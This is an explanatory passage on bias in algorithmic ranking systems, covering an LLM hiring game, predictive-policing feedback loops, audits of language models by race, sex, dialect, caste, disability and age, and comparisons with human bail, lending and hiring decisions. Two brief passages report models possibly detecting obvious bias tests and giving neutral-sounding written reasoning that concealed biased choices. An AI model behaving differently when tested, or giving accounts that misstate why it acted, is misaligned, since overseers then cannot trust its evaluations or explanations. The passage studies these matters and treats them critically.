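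In a version with real labels, the candidates were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and the jobs were ones that Americans associate with those groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the candidates about as strongly as before, but the score for change between games fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, which suggests that much of this sorting came from stereotypes in the training text.

Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, it scored only 0.30 for change between games, even with the invented names. The researchers also had each model fill single vacancies with no feedback, and pooled 400 choices per model. Claude's stratification index on these was 0.23. They treat this as reassuring because it is below the random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline is for games of 40 hires. With 400 hires divided evenly among the groups, chance would give only about 0.02. Claude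 may therefore have begun with a mild association between the names and the jobs, though an uneven division of hires among the groups could also have raised its score. Most of the other models show little sign of such an association, particularly when asked to reason first.

### What reduced the sorting

Asking a model to reason before choosing usually lowered the index slightly, but often not by enough to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made no clear difference for three of four models. It lowered the index for the fourth, Qwen, to 0.91, still above the human score. Changing the story didn't lower the index much either. The average score was 1.13 when the story was about placing refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when it was about placing conscripts in army camps.

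Making success rare had a larger effect. When only 10% of hires succeeded, Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 answering directly but 0.31 when it reasoned first. The simple program with two groups suggests a reason, because it starts by estimating everyone's chance of success at 1/2. If the true rate is 90%, that estimate is too low, and a single success puts one group ahead of untried groups. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate is too high, so most hires fail and the program moves on to someone new. Bai and colleagues found that lower success rates also made people's hiring more even.

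Employers can't make their jobs harder to encourage exploration, so Wu and colleagues also tried more realistic success rates. They asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population would succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o had sorted the least of any model when the success rate was 10%, but with these rates its score rose to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned first.

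In the refugee version, giving the models more information about candidates reduced sorting by ethnicity. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index for ethnicity by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Real applications contain much more than a group label, so they may also lead to less sorting by ethnicity. But the researchers assigned age and education at random, and the index measured sorting only by ethnicity. A model that stopped treating ethnicity as the reason for chance failures might have started treating age as the reason, which the index would not have measured.

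The researchers told models to be fair, told them that they valued equality, or described the city as a place that cared about fairness. These appeals sometimes reduced the sorting, but much less than adding a bonus for diverse hiring to the stated goal. With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini sorted less than random assignment would. A model can do this by deliberately rotating the groups through each class of job.

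The models' response to the bonus shows that they could spread their hires when they had a reason to. It doesn't show that they became better at learning about the groups, since rotating among the groups earns the bonus whatever the results are.

### What the hiring game leaves out

Every candidate in the main experiment had the same 90% chance of success, so a model could expect 36 successful hires out of 40 whether it rotated the groups, picked at random or sorted them completely. The experiment shows that early luck can determine whether groups are treated equally when equal and unequal treatment serve the goal equally well, and that it affected these models' choices more than people's. It doesn't show that optimisation favours hierarchy, because sorting neither helped nor hurt the goal in the prompt.

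Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the groups did differ. Each group had a 90% success rate in one class of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a class 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of hires made no difference. The researchers conclude that the models couldn't adapt their exploration to use the extra rounds.

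However, this test was very hard, because forty hires spread over four groups and four classes of job come to two or three per combination, far too few to tell 90% from 85%. Someone who divided the hires evenly and then named the group with the best record would be right only about a third of the time after 40 hires, and about 39% after 80. The models did worse than that, so they may well have explored badly, but most of their errors would have happened even if they had divided the hires evenly.

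The diversity bonus also has a bigger downside when groups really differ. In another test, each group was suited to a different class of job, and models with the bonus made fewer successful hires because it penalised correct matches. An employer that doesn't know whether groups differ in a particular job can't tell in advance whether the bonus would reduce its successful hires.

Real hiring differs from the game in other ways. The models learned the result of each hire immediately, whereas an employer may wait a year to find out whether someone was a good choice. Many ranking systems also don't learn from each decision. The call-centre retailer's formula stays the same until someone refits it, and by then one failed hire is a single record among thousands. The experiment is more relevant to an AI agent that handles a stream of vacancies and remembers how earlier hires turned out.

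The hierarchy changes from game to game, which also limits how broadly the result applies. If a thousand employers each ran their own agent, some agents would steer Tufas into medicine and others into cleaning, and the city as a whole might have no hierarchy. A shared hierarchy needs something to link the decisions, such as one agent with one memory working for many employers. Communication between agents might also link them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interaction between language models can amplify their individual biases, introduce new ones or override the models' own preferences, and that the outcome depends on the number of models.

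### Loops that produce their own evidence

In policing, many decisions do feed into one record. The example in the previous section took patrol levels as given and showed how uneven patrols distort arrest data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2018) asked what happens when software uses such data to decide where to send the next patrol.

They modelled the process as drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each of two districts, which have equal crime. Every day the software draws a ball and sends police to that district. If the officers find a crime, the software returns the ball and adds another for the same district. If they find nothing, it only returns the ball. A district where police happen to find more crime early on has more balls, so it gets more patrols, which find more crime there. In the long run every split of patrols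 between the districts is equally likely. There is a 40% chance that one district ends up with at least 80% of the patrols, and its crime record will seem to justify the extra policing.

If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, the model eventually sends it nearly all the patrols. Giving each discovered crime less weight where patrols are more frequent fixes this. If police visit one district four times as often, a crime found there should count a quarter as much. Patrols then become proportional to actual crime. This works because the software records where it sent the police, but it can't correct for crimes that officers overlook in one district and record in the other.

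In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann study hiring committees that tend to prefer candidates who resemble their members. The people a committee hires later join it, so each choice changes how the committee will judge future candidates. In the hiring game, the feedback accurately showed whether each hire had succeeded, but here it is biased because the observer sees only the value that the committee assigns to a candidate.

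### When a false belief becomes true

In the examples so far, enough extra evidence would expose the error. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, describes an error that is harder to correct. In their model, workers decide whether to acquire a skill based partly on how employers will treat them if they do.

Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 among the workers in each of two groups. Employers can't see who has trained, so they use a test. Trained workers get a clear pass 20% of the time and an unclear result 80% of the time. Untrained workers fail 60% of the time and get an unclear result 40% of the time. Employers hire everyone with a clear pass and no one who fails. They hire someone with an unclear result only if that person is more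 likely than not to be trained.

- If employers trust group A, they hire its members with unclear results. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 40% to 100%, which is worth $6,000, so 60% of the group trains. Of those with unclear results, 75% are then trained.
- If employers distrust group B, they hire only its members with a clear pass. Training raises the chance from 0% to 20%, which is worth $2,000, so 20% of the group trains. Of those with unclear results, only 33% are then trained.

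Employers' beliefs about both groups are accurate, even though the groups began with the same abilities and costs. An employer that tried hiring a few members of B whose results were unclear would find that two-thirds of them lacked the skill, and would probably stop. A ranking system trained on these records would also predict accurately. To change the outcome, enough employers would have to treat B better for long enough that its members found training worthwhile.

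Coate and Loury also found that requiring equal hiring rates might not end the stereotype. The requirement can end it if employers respond in a way that makes training worthwhile. But if employers meet it by lowering their standard for B so far that its members can get the job without the skill, those members have less reason to train, and the stereotype persists.

### Rewarding a hiring system for exploring

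When the problem is missing evidence, a system can be designed to value collecting it. One common method adds a bonus to each candidate's score that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the program that hired one person from A, who failed, has since hired 50 people from B, of whom 45 succeeded. Its estimates are 0.33 for A and 0.88 for B. If it adds three standard deviations of its uncertainty to each, A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.02, so the program next hires from A.

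An uncertainty bonus shrinks as evidence comes in, whereas the diversity bonus that Wu and colleagues tested rewards an even spread of hires no matter how much evidence the system has. If A's members really succeeded only a third of the time, a program with an uncertainty bonus would learn this after some more hires and rarely pick them again. Bai and colleagues tested something in between on people. Participants received a bonus for choosing options they had seldom tried, and this made their hiring much more even. Bai and colleagues warn that institutions might resist paying explicitly for demographic diversity.

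The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested an uncertainty bonus in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using records of applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They compared ways of choosing whom to interview. Conventional algorithms, which pick the candidates with the best predictions, chose people the company was more likely to hire than the recruiters' picks, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The algorithm with the bonus also chose people the company was more likely to hire, and its selections were more diverse than the recruiters'.

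So exploring didn't require this company to accept worse candidates, at least by its own measure. The bonus can favour under-represented applicants because the company has seen fewer people like them, which makes its predictions about them less certain. An applicant from a small group might gain little if their background resembled that of many past candidates. The measure of quality was whether the company eventually hired the person, so exploring would not correct for any prejudice among its interviewers.

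## Do language models rank people differently by race, sex, caste or disability?

At the start of the hiring game, most of the language models didn't clearly associate Tufas or Wekis with any job. Real groups are different, because developers train language models on a great deal of writing about women, Black people and disabled people.

Language models are trained in two main stages. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and it learns whatever patterns improve its predictions, including which names, jobs and character traits tend to appear together. They then use alignment training, which adjusts the base model using example answers and ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Some of those examples deal with prejudice, so this stage can weaken or even reverse associations learned in the first.

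An employer can compare two applicants by putting the vacancy and both CVs into a prompt and asking the model to answer "1" or "2". The model calculates a probability for each answer. A first name or a stated disability might shift that probability only slightly, but software that always takes the more probable answer treats 51% the same as 99%. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advertisement also mattered, with models favouring non-White candidates over White ones when it used inclusive language and marking non-White candidates down when it used coded language about cultural fit.

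Most of the evidence comes from counterfactual audits, like the one of anonymised CVs in Singapore. In these audits, researchers change only a group-linked detail in a person's description and record whether the model's decision changes.

### Stating a stereotype and acting on one

A model can describe a group favourably when asked about it and still rank the group's members lower. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models in their study described African Americans in fairly positive terms when the prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then recent models trained with human feedback. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues,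 2026) reports that models also suggested less prestigious jobs in response to the dialect.

Those models are now old, but *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a similar test of 19 newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the writers of 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written once in standard American English and once in African American English with the same content. All 19 judged writers hireable less often when their introductions were in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. They also called those introductions professional less often, by 77 points.

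In a separate test, Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographical texts, and the hireability result was reversed. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3 points, and they favoured Arab names by nearly 8. Yet 18 of the 19 also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. An auditor who signalled race only by name and asked only about hiring would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

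Törnberg suggests that alignment training has concentrated on the bias auditors can notice most easily, which is a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine how developers trained the models. It also doesn't establish that the models marked the dialect down because of race. Text full of dialect features is also informal, so the models may have been penalizing informality, and the test included no informal text in other dialects for comparison. An applicant who writes this way loses out in either case, though probably less often in a CV than in a chat interview or a message to a recruiter.

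*Dialect vs Demographics* points to two possible sources of the penalty. Base models are trained on little African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Reward models, which grade answers during alignment training, also often score text in the dialect lower. Alignment training could therefore teach a model both to avoid insulting Black people and to treat their dialect as bad writing.

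The penalty may be worse in a ranking than in a single judgment. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) tested models on pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two varieties of English. The models attached stereotypes to the dialect more strongly when they saw both tweets together. Further training to treat the two alike reduced the average disparity when the models judged each tweet alone, but didn't reliably reduce it when they compared the two.

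### Caste in matchmaking

Stating a bias is harder to separate from acting on it when a prompt asks a model to judge how other people would react. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima Alunty*, audited five models on arranged marriage in India, where caste still strongly affects who marries whom. Caste is a hereditary ranking with Brahmins at the top, followed by Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. Dalits, once called "untouchables", are outside and below all four.

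The researchers took 200 anonymised profiles from the matrimonial website Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, combining five castes with five levels of income. They asked the model to rate each profile from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste and sex who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

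The models rated same-caste matches highest, up to about 30% above matches between castes. Ratings generally fell as the distance between the two castes grew, with an additional penalty for Dalits. For a Dalit man, for example, GPT-5-nano gave Shudra women an average of 5.65 and Brahmin women 4.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the steepest hierarchy, while a very small Qwen model rated all castes about the same. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

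These ratings don't show that the models themselves prefer Brahmins, as Naik and colleagues point out. A 2012 national survey found that only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines. If a traditional Brahmin family would object to a Dalit groom, a low score for social acceptance accurately predicts other people's prejudice. Running the same test without the traditional family would help show how much of the hierarchy comes from that part of the prompt. But a matchmaking site that ordered profiles by these ratings would put the prejudice into effect, because even people who don't care about caste would see Dalit profiles lower down.

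### Hiring in 177 occupations

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the broadest test of hiring so far. The researchers created 100 fictional candidates for each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of American employment. They took education, experience, grades and skills from labour market data. Each CV had eight versions, with a section that stated whether the candidate was male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. A model then chose between two candidates with different qualifications, 70,800 times in all. Because both the qualifications and the labels varied, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

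The study tested 20 models with alignment training, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models. The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. On average, the aligned models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones, but some favoured disabled candidates.

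A 13% advantage means that when a man and a woman have the same qualifications, the model picks the woman only about 53 times in 100. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. Being Black helped about as much as eight extra months of education, and being disabled hurt about as much as having six months less.

The labels also changed how the models treated the rest of the CV. Aligned models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. But when a CV listed no work experience, the models marked women and disabled candidates down more than others. A woman or disabled candidate with such a CV could therefore benefit much less from the label than the averages suggest.

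### What alignment training changed

Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their base versions to find out where these effects came from. They report that alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

These percentages are relative to base models that barely responded to anything on a CV and chose almost at random. Alignment training also raised the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. In the table, calculated from the published coefficients, the middle columns give the chance that the first candidate beats an otherwise identical rival, and the last two convert the same effect into months of work experience.

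| Comparison | Chance, base models | Chance, aligned models | Months of experience, base | Months of experience, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Relative to the weight the models gave experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly after alignment training, and the penalty for disability shrank. Much of the training's effect was to make the models respond more strongly to everything in an application. After the training, a disabled applicant loses more often to an equally qualified rival, as the researchers say, but needs less extra experience to make up for the penalty.

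Wang and colleagues also examined the internal states of some of the models. In Olmo-3-32B, an open model from the research institute AI2, they started with two candidates labelled as White, male and not disabled. They changed one label on the first candidate and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that person. They then subtracted the same measurement for the base model to isolate the change made by alignment training. At the last layer, this change was +0.440 for "Black", +0.267 for "female" and −0.083 for "disabled". Disability also had the lowest average across layers in the two other models they examined this way.

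The training data may explain the disability penalty. Olmo's public alignment data include 110,295 conversations about safety. Disability appears in 4.6% of these, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Conversations that argue for the group's equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the hiring results, but it is a correlation in a single family of models, and safety conversations are only about 5% of the data. A stronger test would be to train the same base model with more material about disability and see whether the penalty disappears.

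### Why audits point in different directions

Earlier audits often found bias against Black applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 gave about 361,000 fictional CVs a score out of 100. The names on the CVs signalled race and sex. Compared with White men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, White women 0.22 higher and Black women 0.38 higher. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, which was about 35% of the applicants, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than similar White men.

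Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, attribute the change since then to newer models. They asked 14 models the same yes-or-no question, whether to call an applicant, and varied only the applicant's name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Some showed no gap, while others favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points or women by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex.

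Every model was given the same task, so this is good evidence that models differ, but the older generation is represented by only one model, GPT-3.5. An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women. Both audits used names and tested GPT-3.5, so the age of the model can't explain why they disagree about sex. They may have used different releases of it, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no.

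*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how much the task matters by giving 14 models appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education in several formats. The appeals were written to resemble crowdfunding campaigns. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, and Hispanic and Asian names also had a small advantage. When the models ranked several appeals together, Black names had no advantage and Asian names came slightly below White ones.

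Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimant's name, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When the stories differed as well, which made the test harder to detect, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. The models may have learned to detect obvious tests of bias. But equal shares are also the right answer when people have identical needs, so the even splits alone don't prove that the models detected the test. The gaps were small compared with the effect of blame. Claimants with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking got $795 more if they said they were doing something about it.

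Tests with simple prompts can miss bias in hiring too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias in models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 when they used simple prompts that warned against discrimination. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that didn't reveal the bias. Simple prompts may miss the bias partly because a lenient prompt lets nearly everyone through, so a slight preference can't affect the result.

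*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some models recommended about 89 cents for women for every dollar for men. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions, while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

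Wording explains part of that difference, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A salary estimate may be partly a forecast of what employers pay, and they pay women less. A model could therefore favour women when it chooses whom to hire and still reproduce the pay gap.

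Results also depend on how an audit signals a candidate's group. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's group outright, so their audit shows how models respond when told the group, but not whether they would infer it from an ordinary CV. Names are closer to what a recruiter sees, but they also suggest class and education. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. It also describes an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan in advance and varied only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

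When a label or name states or suggests an applicant's group, recent models often slightly favour women and Black applicants in selecting people for jobs. This doesn't hold for pay, dialect or disability, and an employer can't assume it holds for its own prompt without testing.

### When many employers use similar models

A bias of a few percentage points matters more if every employer's software has it. Suppose ten employers each interview 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, about 0.1% of younger applicants and 0.6% of older ones get no interviews. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer about the same person, those figures become 50% and 60%. Each employer's bias is the same in both cases, but anyone the shared model rejects gets no interviews.

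Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, measured how close ten open models, each from a different provider, come to this. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name to signal race and sex, and the graduation year to signal an age under 35 or over 45. They tested each model before and after alignment training, using 760 vacancies in 76 occupations.

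The aligned models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants, but only the change in age bias was consistent across models. Alignment training increased the average penalty for older applicants from 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points, and the penalty grew in eight of the ten models. The average changes for race and sex were smaller, and a few unusual models accounted for much of them. In Olmo, the only model whose training stages could each be examined, the age penalty increased when developers trained it on example answers. The same stage did most to improve its use of skills and job history.

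Bone and colleagues then compared pairs of models before and after alignment training. The correlation between two models' responses to changes in race, sex and age rose by an average of 0.092 after training. When their choices were averaged across race, sex and age, the correlation rose by 0.377. Most of the new agreement therefore seems to come from the models getting better at recognising the same qualifications.

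The researchers count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% and the aligned models 17.3%. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the aligned models' rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, and age explained most of the spread. On average, aligned models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

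After alignment training, exclusion was more unequal in absolute terms but less unequal in relative terms. Base models excluded 2.9% of the best-off group and 8.3% of the worst-off, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. In aligned models the gap was 9.5 points, but the highest rate was less than twice the lowest, compared with nearly three times in base models. The level of exclusion depends heavily on the format. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the aligned models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group.

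Bias shared by hiring models is a different problem from discrimination by human employers, which field experiments have found varies a great deal from one company to the next. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another company, and a regulator can go after the worst offenders. If ten models share a modest penalty for age, there may be no worst offender, and an audit of any single model would show a gap of only a few points.

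We can't tell from the experiment how many people this would shut out of real jobs. Every model compared the same applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy. A real applicant faces different rivals at each company, which would reduce the agreement between models. But many employers may buy the same model, and its decisions would presumably agree more than those of ten different models. Employers also write their own prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found that these can change the size of a bias, so the agreement might be weaker in practice than in the experiment, where every model got the same prompt.

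## Do ranking systems favour or disfavour groups more than human decision makers do?

Most of the audits described so far compare a system with equal treatment. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs to compare it with the people who would usually choose in its place. Suppose the retailer's formula selects women for interviews at 0.85 times the rate of men. If its recruiters used to select women at 0.75 times the rate of men, the formula has helped women, even though a gap remains, but if the recruiters' ratio was 0.95, it has made the gap wider.

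For a fair comparison, the recruiters and the formula would have to choose from the same applicants and fill the same number of places, since selection ratios tend to fall as selection gets stricter. Even then, the ratios wouldn't show which method selected better. The retailer can't judge that without knowing how long the people it rejected would have stayed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers have studied this problem closely in American bail decisions, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can check whether the algorithm was right, because the defendant had no chance to miss a court date or commit another crime.

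Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got round part of the problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 70 do. Researchers can have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, and they know whether each of the other 800 missed court. If only 55 did, using the algorithm would have led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's decisions, with the same 200 people jailed in total.

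This method can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate an algorithm that makes every decision, researchers also have to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues ran such a simulation and found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They also report that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

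The estimate for jailed defendants is the weak point. If a judge noticed something worrying in court that the file doesn't record, the people she jailed were riskier than released people whose files look the same. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

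### Loans

In 2020 the US government set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses through the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government fixed the terms and guaranteed repayment, so lenders had no reason to care about a borrower's credit risk. This makes the programme useful for detecting prejudice.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues estimated the race of the business owners who received 4.2 million of these loans (*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, 2024). Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, which process applications almost entirely by software, but 3.3% of those made by small banks.

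Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders almost at random. Applicants had no say in where theirs went, so the results don't reflect Black owners choosing to apply to fintech lenders more often. The banks were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to similar firms with other owners, while the fintech lenders showed no racial gap.

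Howell and colleagues also followed small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that hadn't automated. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but 4.3 points remained after accounting for such differences. The increase was larger in places with more hostility towards Black people, which suggests that automation left less room for prejudice.

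The software in these banks checked payrolls and processed forms but didn't rank anyone by predicted repayment. The study therefore offers strong evidence about removing human discretion but little about replacing it with a risk score.

Mortgage lenders use risk scores. They usually enter an application into government underwriting software, which can't use race or neighbourhood, and then make their own decision. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) examined both steps in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* In 2018 and 2019, lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The software was also less likely to approve Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were on average over 40 points lower than White applicants' scores.

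Among applicants with the same software recommendation and similar recorded finances, lenders rejected Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A study from the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Most of today's overall gap in rejection rates therefore comes from financial differences that both the software and the lenders consider.

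Even the last 1 or 2 points may not all be due to discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at strict ones. That is the pattern to expect if strict lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. But strict lenders also reject more borderline applicants, which gives any prejudice more chances to affect decisions.

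A lender can also treat groups equally when approving loans but charge them different interest rates. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Black and Latino borrowers together pay over $450 million a year in extra mortgage interest compared with White borrowers of equal risk. The gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders for the most common type of government-backed loan, but it was smaller at fintech lenders for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

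An earlier version of this research found a bigger advantage for algorithms in approvals. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the published version's rejection estimates don't account for credit scores. In their own data, they find no clear sign that fintech lenders discriminate less.

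### Hiring

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, a selection ratio of about 0.92.

Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could say with high confidence that 23 companies discriminated. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so men and women did equally well on average. Some of the companies probably used screening software. However, the gaps varied little between the providers that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that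 algorithms explain the differences.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared people and software on one platform. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can look through or skip. The site hides candidates' names, photos and sex from recruiters. For 58,765 vacancies, Kaya and Bogers compared the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted with the share of men.

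| Who chose | Women's selection ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them and also searched | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software did best together. But recruiters chose which vacancies to use the software for, partly based on industry and difficulty. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the vacancies where they didn't. The software made its lists before the recruiters chose, so this difference of about 0.03 must come from the vacancies. It could explain most of the 0.04 difference between the last two rows.

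The evidence that recruiters did better than the software is more convincing. For vacancies where recruiters looked at the software's recommendations, the people they contacted had a ratio of 0.854, while contacting the top recommendations would have given 0.710. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned recruiters' habits from the years when they could still see names and photos.

A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each role, the vendor trains a model on how at least 50 current employees played, and the model then either recommends each applicant or doesn't.

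Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics researchers had earlier published similar pooled figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and found that 10.6% of those with enough data had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to be explained by chance. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

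The pymetrics study can't establish that the tools increase racial bias, because nobody recorded how recruiters would have judged the same applicants. The researchers' summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), nevertheless states that they "increase racial bias". We also can't compare the pooled ratio of 0.90 with the 0.92 from the fictitious applications. Kline and colleagues varied names at random among otherwise comparable CVs, so their gap measures discrimination by name. The pymetrics gap could also reflect differences in how real applicants played the games.

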